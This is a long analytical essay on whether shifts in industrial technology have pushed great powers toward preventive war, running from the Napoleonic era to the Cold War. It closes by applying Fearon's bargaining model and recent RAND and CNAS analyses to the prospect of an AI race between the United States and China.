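Industry had more influence on how long Britain could fight. Cotton goods made up about two-fifths of British exports by the end of the wars, and a growing economy helped the government collect a new income tax and pay its allies about £65 million in subsidies. This fits the war-chest argument, though the wars were not much deadlier than earlier ones. Goldstein estimates that the great powers lost 156,000 men a year in battle at the peak of the Napoleonic Wars, compared with 124,000 in the Seven Years'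 War. Conscription alone could explain the increase.

### Railways, Crimea and Prussia

By 1850 Britain had almost 10,000 kilometres of railway, the German states about 6,000, France about 3,000 and Russia about 500. Russia was falling behind when the Crimean War began in 1853, but this does not explain the war. Tsar Nicholas I claimed a right to protect Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire. He thought the empire was about to collapse and wrongly expected Britain to cooperate in dividing it. Britain and France fought because they feared Russia would gain control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean.

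The industrial gap did affect the fighting. British and French troops arrived by steamship, while Russian reinforcements had to march because Russia had no railway south of Moscow. The war also sped up railway building in Russia. The government encouraged it after the defeat, and the network grew from about 1,600 kilometres in 1860 to almost 11,000 in 1870.

Prussia's wars against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 are more plausible examples of technology contributing to war. The German states' share of world manufacturing rose from about 5 percent in 1860 to 8.5 percent in 1880, while France's stayed near 8 percent. Railways also helped Prussia move troops. In 1866 it had five lines running to the Austrian frontier, while Austria had one. But the Prussian minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, wanted to bring the German states under Prussian control and chose moments when his rivals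 had no allies. He was not trying to fight before Prussia declined. In 1867 Helmuth von Moltke the elder, the chief of the general staff, pressed for war with France before it could finish reforming its army, but Bismarck refused.

French leaders had more reason to fear the future. After 1866 Prussia headed a confederation of about 30 million people, compared with France's 38 million, and the southern German states seemed likely to join it. A theory of shifting power would predict French alarm, but this shift came from Prussia's victory over Austria and the annexations that followed. Germany's later lead over France in manufacturing also came partly from war, because the peace of 1871 gave Germany Alsace, with its textile mills, and part of Lorraine.

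### Germany's fear of Russia in 1914

Electricity, steel and chemicals spread from the 1880s into the 1920s, and Germany and the United States gained most from them. Between 1900 and 1913 Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 18.5 to 13.6 percent, while Germany's rose from 13.2 to 14.8 percent. Russia's share slipped from 8.8 to 8.2 percent, yet Russia's growth frightened German leaders.

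In *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, published in German in 1961, the German historian Fritz Fischer made this fear central to his account of the war's origins. He described how increases in the French and Russian armies shook German confidence. The Russian army was due to reach a peacetime strength of 2.2 million men in 1917. Moltke the younger, now chief of the general staff, asked the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war. Jagow refused but later admitted that the request had influenced him during the crisis of July 1914.

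In *The Illusion of Limited War*, Jarausch (1969) used the diary of Kurt Riezler, an assistant to Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. Two general staff studies, one on Russia's railways and one on its growing power, had reached the Foreign Office just before Austria asked for German support against Serbia. Bethmann told Riezler that the future "belongs to Russia" and that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. In 1918 he conceded that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and he recalled the generals' claim that Germany could fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later.

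Fischer concluded that by early July German leaders had decided to use the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, to start a continental war. In a later book he traced the decision to a meeting that Kaiser Wilhelm II held with his military chiefs in December 1912. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Fischer and his follower Imanuel Geiss also found a surge of German press articles that argued for preventive war and warned that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany struck first.

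*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) reviews the dispute over this thesis. Marc Trachtenberg points out that Fischer produced no proof that German leaders decided on a European war in early July, when most of them thought Austria could defeat Serbia without Russia intervening. Almost no historian still accepts the claim about 1912, and Fischer denied in 1988 that he had made it. Moltke was also less confident than Fischer suggested, having predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be long and would exhaust both peoples. German leaders did little to prepare their economy for war, as they should have if they had planned it for years.

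The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Trachtenberg cites, thinks Germany could and should have spent more on defence. It was spending about 3.5 percent of national income, and in Ferguson's view domestic politics kept it from spending more. German leaders concluded that they could not win the arms race. If Ferguson is right, Germany was losing ground to its rivals because of its tax system, even though it was gaining from the new industries.

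Jarausch argues that Bethmann took a calculated risk. Bethmann hoped most for a quick Austrian victory over Serbia that would split Russia from France. He would accept a war against Russia and France, which the generals expected to win, but not one that also brought in Britain. A month before the crisis, he had rejected a preventive strike because he thought it would topple thrones. Dale Copeland, whose theory expects the strongest military power to attack when it foresees its own decline, thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a local one. The Riezler diary fits Jarausch's account better. In both accounts, fear of Russia led Germany either to seek the war or to accept a risk that it had avoided during the Balkan Wars of 1912–13.

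According to Trachtenberg, the historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war at all. That is hard to reconcile with what Bethmann said in 1918, but by then he was defending his record and had reason to stress the danger Germany had faced.

Trachtenberg's main objection is that other governments thought in similar terms. General Édouard de Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, had favoured war in 1913 because France and Russia were ready and Austria was in confusion. On 30 July 1914 he wrote that there would never be a better strategic opportunity, although he privately thought the French army would be better prepared a year later. Copeland replies that France and Russia preferred peace and mobilised only because they believed Germany was about to fight. The historian Stephen Schuker adds that preventive thinking in those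 countries was largely confined to soldiers, who had little say. He also notes that Germany had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would turn hostile. Robert Jervis, who introduced the exchange, does not think German fears were unreasonable.

Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a good year for war. In a simple model of shifting power they would not all agree, because a side that is getting stronger should want to wait. According to a notice from his research institute at Columbia University (SIWPS, *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, 2014), he explains the puzzle by alliance anxieties and domestic politics. The documents fit the part about alliances, since a Balkan crisis made each side surer of its allies. Bethmann told Riezler that Germany had a chance of winning if war began in the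 east, with Germany fighting for Austria rather than having to ask Austria to fight for Germany. The French general staff had concluded in 1912 that a war over Serbia would favour the Entente, the alignment of France, Russia and Britain.

More recent research spreads the blame more widely. Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014) describe a more culpable Serbia, a more aggressive Franco-Russian alliance, and a more desperate Austria-Hungary. One contributor to the scholarly discussion *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014) still calls Russia's growing military power the most fundamental structural change of the decade before the war.

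Russia's rise before 1914 is the best evidence so far that a shift in power moved leaders towards war. German leaders expected the shift by about 1917. It came from Russia's growing army and its new railways, some of which were paid for with French loans, rather than from electricity, steel or chemicals. Railways belonged to the previous technology transition, in which Russia was still catching up, and Berlin worried more about Russia's military growth than about its factories.

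### How Britain gave way to the United States

Britain faced a much larger industrial shift in the same years but did not fight the United States. The American share of world manufacturing rose from about 15 percent in 1880 to 24 percent in 1900, already more than Britain's, and to 32 percent in 1913. In *Safe Passage*, Schake (2017) calls the handover from Britain to the United States the only peaceful transition of hegemonic power in history. She follows it through nine crises or periods of tension, from 1823, when the United States warned European powers to stay out of the Americas, to the Second World War.

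Around 1900, Britain and the United States had three disputes, over Venezuela's border with British Guiana, a canal across Central America, and the border between Alaska and Canada. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* says that the United States won a complete diplomatic victory in all three, and that the British showed little resentment and played down their losses. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* explains that Britain was overextended and weaker than the United States in the Western Hemisphere. A 1901 treaty gave the United States the right to build the canal, and the Alaskan dispute ended in 1903. In 1904 the British government stopped planning for a war with the United States.

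Bargaining theory predicts that a slow shift in power will end this way. The concessions were also easy to make. None of these disputes threatened Britain itself, the American army was tiny, and Britain needed its ships closer to home to face Germany. A war would also have put Canada at risk. Britain's best chance of a preventive war had come during the American Civil War. In autumn 1862 the cabinet discussed proposing a settlement between North and South, which might well have made the division permanent, but dropped the idea.

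Many writers give culture more credit. Kreißig, for example, attributes this peaceful transition to shared culture. Schake argues more specifically that the two countries came to resemble each other as Britain became more democratic and the United States more imperial in outlook. Her version is more persuasive, since a common language had not prevented the War of 1812. A Times Higher Education review of her book, *Safe Passage*, emphasises how contingent the outcome was and suggests that any challenger to the United States is unlikely to rise as peacefully.

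The transition, though called peaceful, was also connected to war. *A Tale of Two Hegemons* (Schake, 2017) describes the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in 1921. Five naval powers agreed there to stop building large warships for ten years and to keep their fleets within fixed ratios, which gave the United States parity with Britain in battleships. By then Britain had spent four years fighting Germany and owed the American government a great deal of money.

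### Mass production, Germany and Japan

Henry Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, and by 1929 Americans owned most of the world's cars. Mass car ownership reached Europe and Japan only after 1945, and the German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 still used about 600,000 horses. If we date the transition by use across all the leading economies, the Second World War came in the middle of it.

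In November 1937, according to notes by his adjutant Friedrich Hossbach, Hitler told his military commanders that Germany had to win new territory by 1943–45 at the latest. After that, its weapons would be out of date and its rivals would have rearmed. In August 1939 he told his generals that the economy could hold out for only a few more years. But Germany had created its temporary military advantage by rearming first, and Hitler had wanted land in the east since the 1920s, so fear of decline influenced the timing of the war more than his decision to fight it.

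Mass production may also have shaped Hitler's aims. The historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that Hitler saw the American economy, with its huge home market and car factories, as a long-term threat, and wanted an empire large enough to match it. On this account, technology would have contributed to war through Hitler's ambition rather than a rival's sudden growth. The Soviet Union's share of world manufacturing grew the most in the 1930s, from about 5 percent in 1928 to 9 percent in 1938. Hitler planned to conquer the Soviet Union eventually, but he signed a pact with it in August 1939.

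Japan is a clearer example of preventive war. In July 1940, a month after France fell, the US Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese naval planners thought they needed at least 70 percent of American strength to have a chance. They had about that much in late 1941 and expected to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. An American embargo was also running down Japan's oil stocks. Many leaders doubted they could win a long war but thought waiting would be worse.

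Their forecast of the shift was right. In 1944 American factories built about 96,000 aircraft and Japanese factories about 28,000. Mass production made the shift possible, but Americans had mass-produced cars for decades without alarming the Japanese navy. The balance moved quickly once Congress ordered ships. This resembles Debs and Monteiro's argument that the dangerous shifts come from military investment, except that the Americans invested openly, and their openness did not deter Japan.

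### Computing, the Soviet Union and Japan's challenge

Large firms and governments began to use computers widely in the 1960s, personal computers spread in the 1980s, and the internet became a mass medium in the 1990s. The Soviet Union fell behind in computing, decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, and never caught up. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told an American journalist in 1983 that modern military power depended on computers, and that American children played with them while many Soviet defence offices had none. Computing explains only part of the Soviet decline, because economic growth had been slowing since the 1960s for many other reasons, including central planning and the cost of the armed forces.

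Soviet leaders feared a surprise American attack. From 1981 their intelligence services looked for signs of one, and the KGB used a computer model to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. American officials who reviewed the episode in 1990 reported that Soviet leaders considered 60 percent safe and 40 percent dangerous, and that the figure had fallen to about 45 by 1984. But under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, the Soviet Union responded to its decline with concessions. He told the Politburo in 1986 that the country could not sustain another arms race. He then signed a treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, cut the army and let the Eastern European governments fall.

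By the mid-1980s Japanese firms were selling more semiconductors than American firms. The US government negotiated a trade agreement on chips with Japan and helped fund a consortium of American chip makers. A 1991 book by George Friedman and Meredith LeBard predicted a war between the two countries, but neither government prepared for one.

### The cases side by side

| Transition | Great powers compared | Change in relative power | Did a war follow? | Did the change move leaders to fight? |
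|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, iron and steam; steam widely used after 1800 | Britain and France | Small before 1792; large by 1830 | Yes, 1792–1815, but it began before steam had spread | No |
| Railways, 1840s–1870s | Britain, France and Russia | Russia fell behind | Yes, 1853–56 | No |
| Railways, 1840s–1870s | Prussia, Austria and France | Prussia gained from industry and from victory | Yes, 1866 and 1870–71 | Partly: France feared what Prussia had won in 1866 |
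| Electricity, steel and chemicals, 1880s–1920s | Germany and Russia | Germany gained in industry; Russia gained soldiers and railways | Yes, 1914–18 | Yes, but the new industries did not cause the feared change |
| Electricity, steel and chemicals, 1880s–1920s | Britain and the United States | The United States overtook Britain | No | No |
| Mass production and the internal combustion engine, 1910s–1950s | Germany and its rivals | Germany gained a brief lead in arms | Yes, 1939–45 | Partly: it affected the timing |
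| Mass production and the internal combustion engine, 1910s–1950s | Japan and the United States | American shipbuilding would leave Japan far behind | Yes, 1941–45 | Yes, together with the oil embargo |
| Computing, 1960s–2000s | Soviet Union and United States | The Soviet Union fell behind, then collapsed | No | No; the Soviet Union made concessions |
| Computing, 1960s–2000s | Japan and the United States | Japan gained in electronics, then stalled | No | No |

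The steam transition supports the war-chest mechanism but contradicts the idea that war follows a transition. Modelski and Thompson still claim that order by dating the transition from the first cotton mills. But industry did not figure in the decisions to go to war in 1792, and Napoleon did not ban British trade until fourteen years after the fighting began.

The Crimean War contradicts power transition theory because the state whose demands started the quarrel was falling behind. Prussia's wars give more support to Lebow and Valentino's argument that wars cause transitions.

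In 1914 and 1941, leaders in Germany and Japan said that their position would soon get worse and that this was a reason to fight, so both cases support the commitment-problem explanation of war. The second case also contradicts Organski's theory, because Japan was nowhere near parity with the United States. In both cases the danger came from a rival's military buildup, Russia's in 1914 and the United States' in 1941, and not directly from a technology spreading through an economy. German and Japanese leaders could name the year by which it would be too late to fight.

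Britain's response to the rise of the United States is the strongest evidence against the claim that changes in leading industries lead to war. The same industries produced the period's largest shift in power, between two great powers with a history of quarrels, and no war followed. The Soviet decline contradicts the claim that fear of falling behind is enough by itself to cause war.

The evidence on leaders' motives is biased. Historians have searched the records of July 1914 far more closely than those of crises that ended without war, and generals often ask for preventive war without getting it. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian chief of staff, proposed war against Serbia 25 times in 1913 alone. We can learn little from a general's request unless we also know why a government that had refused it before now agreed. Bethmann's change of mind between June and July 1914 is therefore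 more informative than Moltke's long-standing wish for war.

### Technologies that came from war

War also influences technology, as it did with Russian railways after 1856. Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) examines six American industries that he regarded as general-purpose technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space. By the definition used here, computing qualifies most clearly, and semiconductors and the internet are parts of it.

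The US Army paid for ENIAC, which Ruttan describes as the first all-purpose electronic digital computer. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed it in 1946, and its first program simulated the ignition of a hydrogen bomb. IBM entered the commercial computer market because of the Korean War, and a contract for a national air-defence system helped persuade it to build computers with transistors. By 1953 the army was funding about half of transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and in 1960 military and related buyers made up almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales. The internet grew out of a network that the Defense Department's research agency began in the late 1960s.

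Private firms made many of the key inventions, though. AT&T's Bell Laboratories developed the transistor while looking for better components for communications, and Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor produced the first integrated circuits. Military buyers contributed most by paying high prices for early, unreliable devices, which let manufacturers learn to make them cheaply. Ruttan concludes that each of the six industries would have developed substantially later without military support. That can't be tested directly, but it seems unlikely that any civilian buyer in the 1950s would have bought on such a scale.

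Military support can also push a technology in a poor direction. The design of the first large American nuclear power station came directly from the navy's decision to develop a submarine reactor. That type soon became one of the industry's standards. By the end of the 1970s, concerns about safety, health and the environment had stopped the industry's expansion.

Ruttan also gives older examples. Watt needed the ironmaster John Wilkinson to bore accurate parts for his engines, and Wilkinson had developed his boring machine to make cannon. American government armouries developed guns with interchangeable parts. Their methods spread to other factories and, according to Ding, took the United States past Britain. Electric power is the main exception. Private firms created the industry, starting with Thomas Edison's laboratory in the 1870s, and Ruttan credits electric power with almost half of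 American productivity growth between the early 1920s and the late 1950s.

This makes coincidences in time even harder to interpret. A researcher who dated computing from ENIAC would find a transition beginning just as the deadliest war in history ended. The two belonged to the same process, but the war came first. Much of Ruttan's evidence also concerns the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing for a war they never fought. This supports Milner and Solstad's finding that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology. Fighting can slow adoption, as it did when American car makers stopped civilian production in 1942.

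### Why computing brought no great war

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious explanation for the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. They made war far more destructive than any possible gain could justify. They also made decline less frightening, because the Soviet Union could fall behind in electronics and still destroy American cities. Gorbachev could cut his army without inviting an invasion. But Soviet leaders' worst fears about computing also came from these weapons. In the early 1980s they worried that accurate American missiles in West Germany, or the missile defences President Reagan proposed in 1983, would leave them unable to retaliate.

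Some scholars give more weight to bipolarity, the division of power between two states. Kenneth Waltz argued that two superpowers watch each other closely and do not depend on their allies, so they are less likely to misjudge each other or be dragged into war. Europe in 1914, where several great powers depended on their allies, fits his argument well. Copeland, however, thinks bipolarity makes a declining power more willing to attack. The Soviet Union declined without attacking, which counts against his argument unless nuclear weapons deterred it. Peace among the great powers continued after bipolarity ended in 1991.

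Alliances best explain why American alarm about Japan never became military. The United States had troops in Japan and had promised to defend it, and Japan spent only about 1 percent of its output on its armed forces, so its growing wealth did not make it more threatening. The Soviet Union also faced a much larger coalition because of alliances. But alliances do not always restrain states, since in 1914 they spread a Balkan war across Europe.

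The pace of change probably mattered as well. Soviet weakness developed over about twenty years, and no Soviet leader could point, as Moltke and the Japanese admirals had, to a date after which defence would be impossible. The collapse of 1989–91 was fast, but by then Gorbachev had already chosen to retreat, and Western governments were not threatening to attack.

Finally, the statistical evidence does not rule out luck, and the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962. Nuclear weapons, bipolarity and alliances were all present, so one peaceful transition cannot show how much each contributed. The border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 provides a little more evidence. Their alliance had broken down, both had nuclear weapons, and Soviet officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its arsenal could grow. The Soviet Union had the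 motive for preventive war that Fearon describes but did not act on it. This favours nuclear weapons over alliances as the explanation for the peace, although China's arsenal was very small and the Soviet Union also had to consider how the United States would react.

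## Whether advanced AI would give states a reason to attack first

In 1914 and 1941, leaders in Berlin and Tokyo could name a year after which it would be too late to fight. Advanced AI might create a similar deadline if it let one state pull far ahead of its rivals within a year or two. A rival that expected this might choose to attack before it happened. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI will shift power between states quickly and by a large amount.
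2. The state that stands to lose will see the shift coming and believe in it.
3. An attack could stop the shift at a cost that leaders would accept.
4. Those leaders expect their rival to exploit them if they wait.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war. They applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. They used three scenarios to examine how the pressure to attack could turn into war, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They assumed that rapid technical progress would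 continue, so their low estimate does not depend on scepticism about the technology.

### How fast AI could shift power

The case for a sudden shift is that AI can speed up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a process in which AI systems help researchers write better algorithms, design better chips and produce more of them. Each improvement yields AI that is better at making the next one. AI systems can also copy themselves, so they could soon outnumber human researchers. This process, which many writers call an "intelligence explosion", could quickly lead from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

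Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if companies keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

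The first stage of this process has begun. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Models from several companies had also broken into real computer systems during security tests, which shows that some of their abilities have obvious military uses. Most objections to the first premise, however, concern the steps between faster laboratory research and national power.

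Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will come through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give a state the chance to dominate. He thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Discoveries also need testing, and factories need time to make new products. This is close to Ding's view that countries gain power as they spread a technology through their economies.

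*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. It concludes that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth or influence. AGI would need to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might prove unworkable in some cases.

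These objections are strongest where power comes from economic growth and weaker for software, which a government can use without building factories or retraining a workforce. A state that became much better at cyberattacks could change its military prospects before AI had done much for its economy. Mazarr's point about unevenness also supports the opposite conclusion, because a state would not need to lead in every field if it gained a large enough advantage in an important one.

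The shift would also have to be large. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a state get its way in every area of power indefinitely. To have one over a nuclear-armed rival, a state would need to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it could accept, which they doubt is possible.

Fearon, whose model underlies the argument for preventive war, also argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures available to nuclear powers, according to Rendall and colleagues' account of his chapter in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He asks, too, how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable,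 as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the possibility, but it gives no reason to think a disarming advantage is likely.

### Whether rivals would believe it

Leaders would start a preventive war over advanced AI only if they took the prospect of it seriously. Rendall and colleagues think many are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because it is still theoretical and policymakers have no experience of anything like it. This complacency may lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI, but it also makes preventive war less likely.

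According to the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash's work implies that if belief in powerful AI makes war more likely, explaining the technology to policymakers could itself raise the risk. The newsletter adds that saying nothing is not clearly better, because uninformed leaders could be caught unprepared.

Political leaders now take AI seriously. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first, and in September 2026 President Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins. But a leader who believes that AI will decide economic competition would have a reason to attack only if they also believed that a rival was a year away from military dominance.

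It is also unclear how far China is pursuing AGI. CNAS considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and judged the truth to be a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide China's AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. Mazarr writes that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further, arguing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States.

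If this is right, Chinese leaders may feel little urgency about American progress. But they could become alarmed without joining an AI race themselves. Patell and Guest recall that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Beijing might similarly assume that the US government controls what American companies develop, even if it does not.

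Leaders would also have to see the shift coming, and AI capability is much harder to measure than a fleet. In 1941, Japanese planners could count American ships under construction and estimate their own relative strength for each of the next three years. Analysts cannot count AI capability this way, and Rendall and colleagues describe the existing tests as imprecise and often inaccurate. Mazarr adds that there is no obvious threshold at which a government should act.

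Bas and Schub's model implies that uncertainty about how AI will shift power should make war less likely. But a government might assume the worst about what a rival is hiding, as Debs and Monteiro's work on secret weapons programmes suggests. Two rival governments could also both overestimate their positions and expect to win. One question in the Perry World House and RAND volume is whether the greater danger lies in this uncertain period before AGI or in the speed of the race itself.

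### What an attack could achieve

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme. They are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and physical attacks on data centres would strike the territory of a nuclear power, because the two leading countries in AI are the United States and China. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

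Even a successful attack might only delay a rival's AI development. The rival's researchers would still know how to build their systems, and its government could rebuild the data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make physical attacks less useful over time.

A state also has less dangerous ways than war to avoid falling behind. Some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and CNAS advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. A government that expected to copy its rival's system within months would have little reason to risk a war. The leading state can use export controls to delay a rival without force, but they could also make the rival feel that time is running out, as the American oil embargo did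 to Japan.

The strongest argument that a state might attack first is that leaders have taken enormous risks before. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and think a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. But by the time a government had enough evidence to persuade it to attack, there might be little time left for an attack to work. The Soviet Union's decision not to strike China's nuclear sites in 1969 is a closer parallel than Cuba, because the Soviet Union was also deciding whether to attack a rival's growing programme.

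### What leaders fear if they wait

Attacking first makes sense only if waiting would be worse. A weaker state might fear most that a rival with a decisive advantage would threaten its survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They give two reasons the United States would find it hard to offer reassurance.

The power shift problem is that promises and incentives that work today might not work later. A government that now respects its rivals because it needs trade or fears retaliation might have neither reason once AI had made it dominant. Rivals would therefore learn little from its good behaviour now about how it would act later. Financial penalties that look large today might also seem trivial after an economic boom.

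The second is the type shift problem. A government's intentions change as officials come and go, and the officials themselves may change their minds once domination becomes possible. A rival could trust the present government completely and still fear its successors. These shifts make the commitment problem worse, but Fearon's basic model leaves them out because its states have fixed preferences.

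Some American proposals would do little to calm such fears. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead and then use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington could afterwards intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. CNAS recommends talks with China about AGI, but it also wants American officials to rehearse how and when they might halt a Chinese AGI project. Both steps may make sense for American planners, but Chinese officials who read about the rehearsals would have less reason to trust the talks.

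AI also gives states a reason to fear a rival whatever its intentions, because the rival could lose control of its own system, which might then threaten everyone. A promise not to exploit an advantage would therefore not fully reassure other states. Advocates of deterrence argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. However, losing control would also harm the state that built the system. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

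Patell and Guest think the fear of trampling is probably weaker than the worst case suggests. A rival would have to be certain that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use that advantage for conquest. If the rival doubts any of these, even modest reassurance may keep it from attacking. If it also expects to catch up later, the reassurance would only have to last until then.

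### The model at AI speeds

Fearon's model can show which of these disputes matter most. In the earlier example, the declining state had a 60 percent chance of winning a war this year, and holding the whole stake forever was worth 20 times as much as holding it for one year. Suppose AI raises the rising state's chance of winning from 40 to 90 percent within a year.

Fearon's formula exaggerates the danger of such a large jump because it allows the declining state's prospects to fall below zero. In reality, a state that can no longer gain by fighting can give way, so it is simpler to compare the declining state's two choices directly. If war would inflict losses of 10 on it, half the value of everything in dispute, attacking now is worth 2 (60 percent of 20, minus 10). If it waits, it gets at most this year's stake, worth 1, and nothing afterwards, so it attacks.

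But a rise from 40 to 50 percent would have the same result, because the declining state already gains nothing from fighting once its own chance of winning falls to 50 percent. Making a one-year shift larger than this does not change the decision, but the cost of war does. If war costs more than 11, the declining state will give way rather than attack, however fast its rival rises, as in the earlier example of nuclear war.

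The table shows how much each assumption must change for peace to hold, both when war is expensive and when leaders expect it to stay limited.

| Question about the rise from 40 to 90 percent | War costs half of everything in dispute | War costs a tenth of everything in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How long must it take for peace to hold? | about 11 years | about 19 years |
| How likely must leaders think it is before they attack? | 47 percent | 5 percent |
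| How long must victory delay the rival for an attack to pay? | about 48 years | about 6 years |
| What share of the stake must the declining state expect to keep each year after the rise? | 5 percent | 47 percent |

In the first row, the rise is spread evenly over the years. In the second, it happens next year or not at all. In the third, the losing side rebuilds its AI programme after the delay and then takes everything. In the last, the rising state concedes this year's whole stake.

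The first row shows why speed matters. Electricity took decades to spread, which is slow enough for peace to hold in this model at either level of war losses. A century's worth of progress in a decade might be too fast for that. But if the losses from war would equal half the value of everything in dispute, leaders would have reason to attack only if they also thought a sudden rise by their rival about as likely as not, and expected victory to hold that rival back for two generations. An attack on data centres could hardly set a rival back that long.

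If leaders think an attack will stay limited, they need much less evidence to launch one. A one-in-twenty chance of a rival's breakthrough would be enough, and so would a delay of about six years. They would also need far more reassurance to hold back, since a promise to leave them a third of the stake would not prevent an attack. The danger is therefore greatest when leaders believe they can sabotage a rival's programme with little loss and without starting a larger war, especially if they are wrong.

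The same comparison offers a possible explanation for Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies. Suppose a state that alone has AGI would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war, but would lose that advantage within a year if its rival caught up. In the model, it attacks if war costs up to 17. A weaker state that has a 40 percent chance of winning and fears its rival will reach 90 attacks only if war costs less than 7. The state with the monopoly accepts a higher cost because it has more to lose and a better chance of winning. Neither would attack if it expected nuclear retaliation to cost several times the value of the stake.

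The calculation leaves out other reasons for restraint, such as allies, public opinion and moral objections. Its exact figures depend on how much leaders care about the future.

### Deterrence, resilience and restraint

Analysts who take the danger seriously disagree about what to do. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction". The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed.

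As Mazarr describes the proposal, each power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, using methods that could range from covert interference to physical damage. If every government expected this response, none would try to win outright. The proposers combined this threat with continued competition and with measures to keep dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips from spreading. They hoped the threat would also discourage projects that risked losing control of AI.

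Within weeks, three RAND researchers replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mazarr has since restated their main criticisms. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither side could destroy enough of the other's AI programme without nuclear weapons, and because an attack would depend on intelligence that is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war. They add that a state might race to reach superintelligence first, since it could then block any attack. They warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and may misread what it sees.

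Mazarr also thinks the proposal reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas the proposal would make the threat of a first strike permanent. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, later replied to their critics that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

If that distrust is justified, reassurance will not work and deterrence may be the best available option. But the figures above also point to a problem with deterrence. A threat of sabotage is believable only if the state can carry it out at little loss to itself, and leaders would also launch such attacks on weak evidence. The proposal would work best if both sides agreed in advance on what would provoke a response and could observe it reliably, but neither condition holds at present.

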